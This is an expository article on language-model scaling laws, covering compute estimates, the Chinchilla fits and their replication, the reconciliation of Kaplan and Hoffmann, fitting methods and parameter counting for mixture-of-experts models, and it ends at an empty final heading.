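# Scaling laws for parameter count and capability, and how they are fitted across different model families

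## What a scaling law is and what goes into one

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the amount of computation used to train it. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Researchers train or collect a range of models, measure each one, and fit a simple curve to the results. They then use the curve to estimate the performance of models that haven't been measured or built yet.

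### Size, data and compute

A language model is a neural network, which is made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and the parameter count N is the number of them. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the network gets better at predicting text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens used in training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

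N and D nearly determine the training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual derivation. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND. For Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³. The rule leaves out, among other things, the work that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. An error of an eighth hardly matters when comparing models whose compute differs by factors of hundreds or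 thousands.

This form of the rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so it has a total count and a smaller active count. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to filling in its model database, uses only the active count in the compute formula.

### Loss and benchmark scores

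A scaling law also needs a numerical measure of performance, and two kinds are common. The older scaling laws use the loss, which is lower for better models. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8.

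Loss is a smooth and sensitive measure, but it is hard to compare between developers. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Two developers who cut the same sentence differently are averaging over different tokens. Dividing by the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens fixes this, but someone must be able to run the model and read its probabilities.

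Comparisons across developers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of problems the model gets right. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad general knowledge, is a widely used example. A benchmark score is closer than loss to what people care about, but if the questions have leaked into the training text, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

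A benchmark score also depends on post-training, which the loss-based laws leave out. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge and varied body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it, with far less computation, on chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Post-training can change a benchmark score substantially without changing N. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A regression of recent benchmark scores on parameter counts therefore needs to account for both.

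### Which models can go into a fit

Whether a model can be included in such a regression depends on what its developer publishes. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but a closed model is available only through its developer's service, and its size is usually undisclosed. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose developers withhold the full training data or recipe, from open-recipe models, whose developers release these as well as the weights. For many models in the first group, N is known exactly, but researchers have to guess some of what went into training.

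A model family here means models of different sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same recipe, such as Meta's Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for the models released by a single provider. These typically share a pre-training method but may differ in size or in whether they have had instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The narrower sense is more useful for studying scaling because size is nearly the only thing that changes within a family.

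### Power laws and fitted lines

Most scaling laws are power laws. A quantity y follows a power law in x if y = a·x^(−b), where a and b are constants. Every doubling of x therefore multiplies y by the same factor. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, doubling the parameter count multiplies the loss by about 0.95, as long as neither data nor compute limits performance. At that rate, halving the loss takes about thirteen doublings, or a model roughly nine thousand times larger.

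Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b·log x, a straight line with slope −b. Papers on scaling therefore draw their graphs on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 100 to 200 billion. A power law that drops steeply and then flattens on ordinary axes becomes a straight line on logarithmic ones, which makes departures from it easy to see.

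Text is never fully predictable, so loss cannot fall to zero. Many versions of the scaling law therefore add a constant floor and apply the power law only to the loss above it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats the fitted law as a local empirical model that holds over the range of the data, and warns against reading it as a universal theorem.

The standard way to find the line is least-squares regression. Of all possible lines, it picks the one for which the squared vertical distances from the points to the line add up to the least. Take an invented family of five models and the percentage of benchmark questions each gets wrong:

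| Parameters (billions) | Doublings above 1 billion | Measured error (%) | Error on the fitted line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 64 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 42 | 41.3 |
| 8 | 3 | 33 | 33.3 |
| 16 | 4 | 27 | 26.9 |

Regressing the base-2 logarithm of the error on the number of doublings gives an intercept of 5.985 and a slope of −0.309. The intercept is the fitted log error at zero doublings, so the fitted error of a 1-billion-parameter model is 2 to the power 5.985, or 63.3%. The slope is the change in log error per doubling. Since 2 to the power −0.309 is 0.81, each doubling removes about a fifth of the remaining errors. Extending the line by one more doubling predicts an error of 21.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

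R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Here it is 0.998. This doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because R² describes only the fit to these five points. A curve with two adjustable constants can pass exactly through any two points and still fit badly elsewhere. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a conventional fit to two small models of the Qwen2.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy would be close to 100%. Its actual accuracy was 12%.

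A line that fits one model family well does not carry over to the next. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measures the error of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, across five families of open models. In every family the points fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no model more than 0.018 away from it. But doubling model size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Predictions for Ministral-3 based on the Qwen3.5 line would therefore be badly wrong, even though probe error follows a straight line unusually closely within each family.

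### From one laboratory's runs to everybody's models

Research on scaling laws in its present form dates from 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models ranging from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and found power laws in model size, data and compute. They advised using most of any extra compute to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They supported this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which used the same compute as Gopher, a model four times larger, and beat it on a wide range of benchmarks.

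Most researchers can't run experiments on this scale, and a typical open family has only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. But by 2024, developers had published hundreds of open models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built their scaling laws from about 100 of these without training any themselves, following earlier work by Owen that had also combined families in one fit. This approach provides a large sample over a wide range of compute, but the models differ in much more than size.

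### Describing, predicting, and asking what size does

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they use the relation between parameter count and capability to predict roughly how capable it will be. Outsiders use a common line to compare developers, since a model family above the line gets more capability per parameter. Forecasters can also use the line in reverse to estimate a model's size from its score. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) calibrates such a method on 19 open dense models to estimate the size of closed ones.

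These uses of the regression do not all have the same goal. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, the last of which is needed for causal claims. A description of scaling covers only the models in the fit, for example that accuracy among these 100 models rises by so many points for each tenfold increase in N. A prediction estimates the score of a new model of a given size, and is reliable to the extent that the new model resembles those in the fit. A counterfactual prediction estimates what would have happened if a developer had doubled N without changing the data, the number of tokens, the architecture or the post-training.

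Hernán and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and estimating a cause's effect with the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant mortality. Women who smoke also differ from those who don't in diet, drinking and access to care. An algorithm can use smoking to predict deaths whatever the reason for the association. Estimating the effect of smoking requires accounting for those other differences, which are confounders, meaning factors that are associated with the supposed cause and also affect the outcome.

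Training tokens can have the same effect. Suppose a developer follows the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues and doubles D whenever it doubles N, which quadruples compute. The slope of scores against N will then predict the next member of that family well, but it will overstate the effect of adding parameters alone. Chinchilla, which was trained on more tokens than Gopher, scores more than seven points higher on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters.

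Inferring the size of a closed model is also a prediction, with N as the unknown. It is less demanding in one way because it needs no causal claim, but it requires the closed model to resemble the models in the calibration set. That resemblance is hard to check because of the same secrecy that makes the estimate useful.

Researchers can also test predictions by leaving some models out of the fit and measuring how far the line misses them. They can't test a causal estimate from observational data this way, because the comparison would require a model that the developer never trained. Adding more variables to the regression doesn't necessarily make the causal estimate more accurate. Size raises benchmark scores largely by lowering the loss, so a regression that held loss fixed would remove most of the effect it was meant to measure.

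Careful design can narrow the gap. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which tests mathematical reasoning in several languages, arranges its models in a grid of families and sizes, and estimates the effect of scale by comparing models that share an architecture, tokenizer and mix of training data. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the design choices behind 92 open models and found that adding these to size and token count cut the error in predicted benchmark scores by 3 to 28%. They said that such data cannot settle causes, and trained 460-million-parameter models to check two of their findings about training data. A similar experiment for size would train models of many sizes with the same recipe, as Kaplan and Hoffmann did.

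## Fitting a scaling law within one family of models

Scaling laws are easiest to fit when one laboratory trains every model, because it can choose N and D and hold nearly everything else constant. Even then, the fits are prone to error. Kaplan's group in 2020 and Hoffmann's in 2022 gave incompatible advice on how large a model to train, and in 2024 other researchers found mistakes in one of the Hoffmann group's fits, which many later papers had relied on.

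### A formula for the loss

Most work since 2022 starts from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that the researcher estimates from the runs. E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor that used the true probabilities of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain however long it trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, since the model takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. Both of these terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, at rates that α and β set.

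The formula adds its terms, so it assumes that doubling N reduces loss by the same amount whatever D is. It also assumes that the model sees each token once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. When good text is scarce, developers train on it several times, so later versions of the law replace D with a smaller "effective" amount of data, which repetition can increase only up to a limit.

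### Three ways of estimating it

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the N that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, C. Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. They assumed that the best N grows as C^a and estimated a in three ways, known as Approaches 1, 2 and 3.

For the training-curve method (Approach 1), the researchers trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded the size of the model with the lowest loss. Fitting a power law to these sizes as a function of compute gave an exponent of a = 0.50.

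In the fixed-compute method (Approach 2), Hoffmann and colleagues set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each. Within a budget, the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest see too few tokens, so loss plotted against the logarithm of N forms a U-shaped curve. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the nine results, which gave an exponent of a = 0.49. The same method gave 0.50 on a set of web pages and 0.53 on computer code.

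The surface fit (Approach 3) estimates all five constants at once from the final losses of all the runs. Raising N by 1% lowers the size term by about α%, but at fixed compute it also cuts the tokens D by about 1%, which raises the data term by about β%. At the N that minimizes loss, these two changes in loss cancel, so α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Combining this with D = C/(6N) gives the exponent a = β/(α + β), which is 0.46 with the fitted constants.

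Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the surface using the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. With ordinary least squares, a few failed runs with very high losses would dominate the fit. They compared the logarithms of predicted and measured loss and set the threshold between small and large errors at 0.001, which is a difference of about 0.1% in the loss. With a higher threshold, the formula fitted the small runs too closely and predicted the large ones poorly.

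The five constants cannot be solved for directly, so an optimizer, a program that improves a guess step by step, has to search for them. It can stop at values where any small change makes the fit worse, even though a better fit exists elsewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result.

### What the published constants predict

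The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083 and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163. Adding the floor, E, gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

Doubling N multiplies the size term by 2^(−0.34), or 0.79, and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the loss falls by 0.0175, to about 1.92. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 14.7%. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same tokens would only reach a loss of 1.85. How these small differences affect benchmark scores is a separate question. Predicting them requires a precise fit, because an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss is as large as the effect of doubling the model.

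Rounding alone makes the published constants miss that standard. The paper's source files contain a more precise β of 0.2849 and slightly different values of E and α. With those values, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.921, which is 0.016 lower than with the rounded constants.

### The replication

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the rounding problem while checking the surface fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a figure in the paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. An error of that size is large compared with the effect of doubling N, though such errors should partly average out over many runs. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and excluded five of them, which had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

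| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Re-fit | Standard error of the re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Relative to their standard errors, the size constants A and α hardly changed, but the floor and the data exponent β changed noticeably. B grew fivefold, which means little on its own because its standard error is so large. Raising B and β together gives nearly the same curve over the range of the runs. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five outliers, B rose to 12,530 while a stayed at 0.51.

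Putting both sets of constants into the formula shows how the change affects the predicted loss. The first column of losses uses the rounded constants from the published text.

| Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss, published constants | Loss, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 140 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.919 | 1.956 |
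| 70 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.908 | 1.957 |
| 35 | 2.8 | 1 | 1.930 | 1.979 |
| 140 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.954 | 1.978 |

Doubling N gives the same benefit under both fits, about 0.0175, but the benefit of doubling D drops from 0.029 under the original fit to 0.017 under the re-fit. The published constants imply that a model half the size of Chinchilla would have used the compute better, even though Chinchilla was built to be optimal. The re-fit removes this contradiction. It puts the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla and the other two methods' recommendations, whereas the original surface fit implied about 70.

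Hoffmann and colleagues also reported an implausibly narrow interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. They obtained it by bootstrapping, which means re-fitting the formula to many random subsets of the runs and seeing how much the answer varies. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the result so small that the optimizer stopped too early. This happened in every bootstrap fit, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the answers varied very little.

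Even a correct fit leaves the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters uncertain. For models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the re-fitted curve is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Bias in the fixed-compute method

The trouble with the surface fit may have led more researchers to use the fixed-compute method, which needs only parabolas and straight lines. DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek have all used it. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that it can give wrong answers even on perfect data.

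One test applied the parabola method to noise-free losses generated from a known formula. If α and β are equal, the loss valley at each compute budget is symmetric and the parabola finds its lowest point exactly. If they differ, one side of the valley is steeper and the parabola's lowest point is slightly off. The shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent a comes out right, but every recommended size is off by the same factor. With the published Chinchilla constants, sampling sizes up to 16 times above and below the optimum understates the best number of tokens by 5%, and sampling within a factor of two reduces the error to 0.3%. With α three times β, the wider range gives an error of 23%.

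A different error arises when the sampled sizes aren't centred on the lowest point, whose location nobody knows before running the experiment. If the centre drifts as the budgets grow, the fitted exponent is wrong, and the error grows as the curve is extended. Czech and colleagues see signs of this drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

On the Llama 3 data, extrapolated to the compute of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the fixed-compute method recommends about 60% more tokens than the surface fit. Czech and colleagues estimate that this would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million. Their estimate assumes the surface fit is correct, since nobody trained the alternative model. But the two methods agreed once the researchers removed off-centre and nearly flat valleys from the data, which suggests that the fixed-compute method was at fault. The waste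 is small next to the 60% error because the valley is shallow. In the table above, doubling or halving the model at constant compute raises the loss by only about 0.005 under the re-fitted constants. The shallowness also makes the valley's lowest point harder to locate.

Their remedy is a more stable version of the surface fit. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary regression finds the best values of those three, and the optimizer has to search only over α and β. In the five-constant search, A and B can change a great deal with almost no effect on the fit, which also explains the huge standard error on B.

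### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had estimated a, the exponent relating the best model size to compute, at 0.73. With ten times the compute, their rule calls for a model about five times larger and less than twice as many training tokens. An exponent of 0.50 multiplies both by 3.2. The difference between the two rules grows with compute, and developers who followed the Kaplan rule built models that were too large for their training data.

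Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and those of Kaplan's group to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower the rate during a run. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for all runs, so the shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down. Two papers from 2024 tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap and that the main causes were more mundane.

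One choice in fitting a scaling law is which parameters to count. A language model begins with an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and ends with an output layer that gives each token a score. Kaplan's group left the embedding table out of the parameter count, N, and left both the table and the output layer out of the compute. These omissions matter mainly in small models, because the vocabulary stays the same size while everything else shrinks.

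Pearce and Song (2024) worked out the consequences mostly by algebra in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. For the models in Hoffmann's study, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they found that the number of embedding parameters is about 47,491 times the cube root of the number of other parameters. Embeddings therefore make up under 5% of the total in a model with a billion other parameters, 18% with 100 million, and half with 10 million. If the vocabulary were four times larger and the model's shape unchanged, embeddings would make up half the total at about 80 million other parameters.

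Leaving out the embeddings lowers N and the computed C by the same factor, which is larger for smaller models. On logarithmic axes, this moves the small-model end of the line down and to the left along a slope of 1, so a line with a true slope of 0.5 becomes steeper. Pearce and Song generated synthetic training curves from Hoffmann's formula over the range of sizes that Kaplan's group had used. Counting parameters in Kaplan's way, they obtained exponents of 0.74 and 0.78, depending on whether they used the original or the re-fitted constants. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave a = 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

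In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) carried out more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Using two text datasets, they first reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it one part at a time.

| Set-up | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
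| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Decay dropped; batch size, learning rate and optimizer tuned by model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's group used the same warm-up length for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens in the reproduction. That was longer than the best total training length for the smallest models, so these models needed extra tokens to get past the warm-up. As a result, the best model at low compute budgets looked smaller than it really was, and the fitted line of best model size against compute came out too steep.

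The last correction is to the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes per weight update. With Kaplan's large fixed batch, the best small models received only a few hundred updates. Tuning the batch size and learning rate together brought the exponent to 0.5, without any learning-rate decay.

The two papers weight the causes somewhat differently, partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan's group measured 0.88 and got 0.73 only after adjusting for batch size. Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted figure, and can do so using only the embeddings and small scale. Porian and colleagues explain the measured figure. When they tuned the batch size but kept the old way of counting and the long warm-up, they got 0.72, close to Kaplan's adjusted value. The breakdown by Porian's group is probably the better guide, because their runs used about a thousand times more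 compute than Pearce and Song's and tested the warm-up directly. Both papers agree on the largest single cause, the uncounted parameters near the vocabulary.

The first row of the table has an R² of 0.998 or higher on both datasets, so a close fit did not rule out these problems. The curve of lowest loss against compute did not reveal them either. In Porian and colleagues' runs, it looked almost the same before and after the corrections. The poor settings had raised the loss at low compute budgets, the missing output layer had lowered the calculated compute, and the two errors nearly cancelled, perhaps by coincidence.

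All of these errors shrink as models get larger, but scaling experiments use small models because large ones are expensive. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters. Published studies still differ in which parameters they count, and exponents based on different counts are not comparable.

### Which runs a reliable fit needs

More recently, researchers have studied how far to trust the extrapolated curve and which runs would make it more reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used four published sets of runs, including the Llama 3 runs and the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. They fitted the five-constant formula in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points, and then looked for other sets of constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the resulting curves gave estimates of the compute needed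 to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

Part of that spread comes from poor optimization, because the standard procedure left the quantity it minimises between 2% and 180% above its lowest possible value. Better optimization doesn't remove the problem, though. In a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei supply an algorithm that finds the full range of predictions from all near-best fits, and argue that forecasters should report that range instead of a single curve. Extending a curve by a factor of 300 is a long extrapolation, but not an unusual one. Chinchilla, for example, used about 190 times the largest compute budget in Hoffmann's fixed-compute experiments.

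The formula itself is another source of error. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested it on two grids of runs and found it accurate in the middle but several percent off in the corners, where a model has far too many or far too few tokens for its size. The cause is the assumption that the size and data terms simply add. In the data, raising N and D together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest. Their version adds one constant, k:

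L(N,D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. On a grid of 134 runs trained for the study, the extra constant cut the average error in predicted loss for much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On an existing grid of about 400 runs, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. For a loss near 2, a 5% error is 0.1, which is several times the reduction in loss from doubling the model's size.

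The new formula can also be fitted with less compute. In a full grid, most of the compute goes into training the largest models for the longest. Videau and colleagues trained small models for many different lengths and larger models only briefly, so their runs form an L along the low-compute edges of the grid. This took about a tenth of the full grid's compute for the existing grid and a fifth for their own, and their formula still predicted the large models to within about 1.5%. Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the same runs, missed by 10% and 15%. It is least accurate at the edges of the grid, where these runs lie, so the best choice of runs depends on which formula is being fitted.

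Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, use an algorithm to choose which training runs to fit. It keeps several plausible fits and picks the run that should most reduce uncertainty about the large models of interest, relative to the compute the run needs. After each result it re-fits and chooses again. They tested it on 65 scaling laws in eight areas, most of which involve more than N and D. In most areas, using about 10% of the total compute, it matched or beat a fit to all the runs. Its selections gave an average R² of 0.79 on the large models, against 0.32 for a fit to the half of the runs that needed the least compute and 0.61 for the half that needed the most. Li and colleagues warn that the method may fail if large models behave in a way that couldn't be anticipated from the small runs or the formula.

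The tuning that Porian and colleagues found so important can also take fewer runs. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a formula that includes batch size, so it can use runs with poorly chosen batch sizes, which other methods discard. It recovers nearly the same rule for the best batch size from 28% of the runs.

Intermediate checkpoints from a long training run provide data on shorter training lengths without extra runs. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), Choshen and colleagues (2024) found that including these checkpoints makes a fit substantially more accurate. They also found that several small models can be more useful than a single large one, because two runs that differ only in their random starting point end with different losses. Hoffmann and colleagues had warned against using checkpoints, since a model whose learning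 rate hasn't yet come down has a higher loss than one that finished training at that length. Both positions can be right, because Porian and colleagues found that learning rate decay matters little for the best model size but a good deal for the loss itself. Checkpoints are therefore safer for estimating a than for predicting L.

Outsiders who fit a scaling law to a published family can't choose the training runs. If the developer trained every size on the same number of tokens, B/D^β is constant and they can't separate it from the floor E. If tokens grew in proportion to parameters, the size and data terms fall together, and a handful of models isn't enough to separate them when α and β are as close as 0.35 and 0.37. A regression on N alone would then overstate the effect of size. Under the re-fitted constants, going from 70 to 140 billion parameters while also doubling the tokens lowers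 the loss by 0.034, about twice the reduction from the added parameters alone.

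## Counting parameters when architectures differ

An MoE model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so a dataset that mixes dense and MoE models has at least two possible size variables, the total parameter count and the active parameter count. In some models the total is more than twenty times the active count.

### How an MoE layer works

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many feed-forward networks instead of one, called experts, each with its own weights. A small set of weights, the router, scores every expert for the current token. The layer runs only the top-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The next token may go to different experts,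 so all of them have to stay in memory.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives enough detail to work out both the total and active parameter counts for an open-weight model. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 36 layers with 128 experts each, and the router selects four experts per token in each layer.

| Component | Parameters (billions) | Used for each token (billions) |
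|---|---|---|
| Experts and routers | 114.71 | 3.58 |
| Attention | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Embedding table | 0.58 | not counted |
| Output layer | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Total | 116.83 | 5.12 |

OpenAI's own active count is 5.13 billion. The small difference comes from rounding and from the routers, which process every token. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses a different convention that includes the embedding table in the active count, which would make it 5.7 billion here.

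The choice of count matters even within this family. The smaller gpt-oss-20b has 20.91 billion total and 3.61 billion active parameters, so the larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but 1.4 times as many active ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the smaller model scores 71.5% and the larger 80.1% at the highest reasoning setting without tools. That is a gain of 3.5 points per doubling of total parameters, or 17 points per doubling of active parameters.

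### Scaling laws with two kinds of size

One solution is to convert each MoE model to a dense-equivalent size, meaning the size of a dense model that would reach the same loss. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, called this the effective parameter count. They trained 168 models, combining six dense sizes with up to 512 experts and three routing methods, and fitted

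log L = a·log N + b·log Ê + c·log N·log Ê + d

Here N is the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off at very high counts. The constants a and b are negative, so more parameters and more experts both lower the loss, but c is positive, so experts help less as N grows. With the constants for the best routing method, 128 experts make a model with 5 million active parameters equivalent to a dense model about ten times larger. At 1 billion active parameters, the equivalent dense model is only 3.8 times larger.

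The benefit disappears where b + c·log N = 0. Clark and colleagues estimated that this happens at 937 billion active parameters for the best method and about 85 billion for the other two, but they trained every model on 130 billion tokens and expected the limit to rise with more training. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* later found MoE models more efficient than dense ones at any size. According to *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the fine-grained paper attributed Clark and colleagues' result partly to the fixed number of tokens and partly to the fixed size of the experts.

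Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, therefore varied the tokens too. They trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. For any given number of experts, their law has the same form as Hoffmann's:

L = m/N_act^μ + n/D^ν + 1.364

The four constants m, μ, n and ν change smoothly with the number of experts. For a dense model they are 30.36, 0.1817, 53.98 and 0.1965, and for eight experts they are 21.83, 0.1676, 119.9 and 0.2338. The higher ν means models with more experts gain more from extra data. On the 30 held-out runs with the lowest loss, the largest error was 0.018.

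One of their eight-expert models has 683 million active and 3.3 billion total parameters. With 16 billion training tokens, the law predicts a loss of 2.579. A dense model trained on the same tokens would need 1.19 billion parameters to match it. With only 2 billion tokens, the matching dense model would need 0.87 billion. Under this law, the size of the dense model that matches an MoE model therefore depends on how many tokens both are trained on.

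An MoE model's dense-equivalent size also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. At equal compute, an MoE model can train on more tokens than a dense model with the same total parameter count, because it uses less compute per token. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained 1.1-billion-parameter models of both kinds with equal compute, and the MoE models reached a lower loss. At equal tokens, the dense-equivalent size under their law is well below the total count.

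Abnar and colleagues start from the total count instead. They define sparsity S as the share of experts that a token does not use, and fit

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ·N^γ) + e

where N is the total count. The fitted δ and γ are both about 0.16, so the fourth term depends on (1−S)·N, which is roughly the number of active parameters. The exponent λ is negative, so the third term shrinks as the model becomes sparser. No term combines D with S, which means that the dense-equivalent size at equal tokens is the same for any D, contrary to the previous law. The formula had an R² of 0.99 on the runs used for fitting but only 0.68 on the sparsest models, which Abnar and colleagues had held out.

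In experiments with a fixed compute budget, sparser models did better when the total parameter count could grow. When the total was fixed, there was a best level of sparsity. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) gives an example with about 6.5 billion total parameters and constant compute, in which the loss was lowest when about 20% of the parameters were active and higher at 9% and 30%. Neither the total nor the active count alone is enough to predict this result, because activating a larger share of the parameters means training on fewer tokens for the same compute.

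Later laws keep total and active size as separate variables. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at Tencent and the University of Macau, adds the number of active experts and the share of experts that every token uses. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach it. It predicts a ratio above 7 when 3.1% of the experts are active and the compute budget is 10²² operations. If both models are trained on the same tokens, the dense-equivalent size is then more than seven times the active parameter count.

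### Testing the geometric mean

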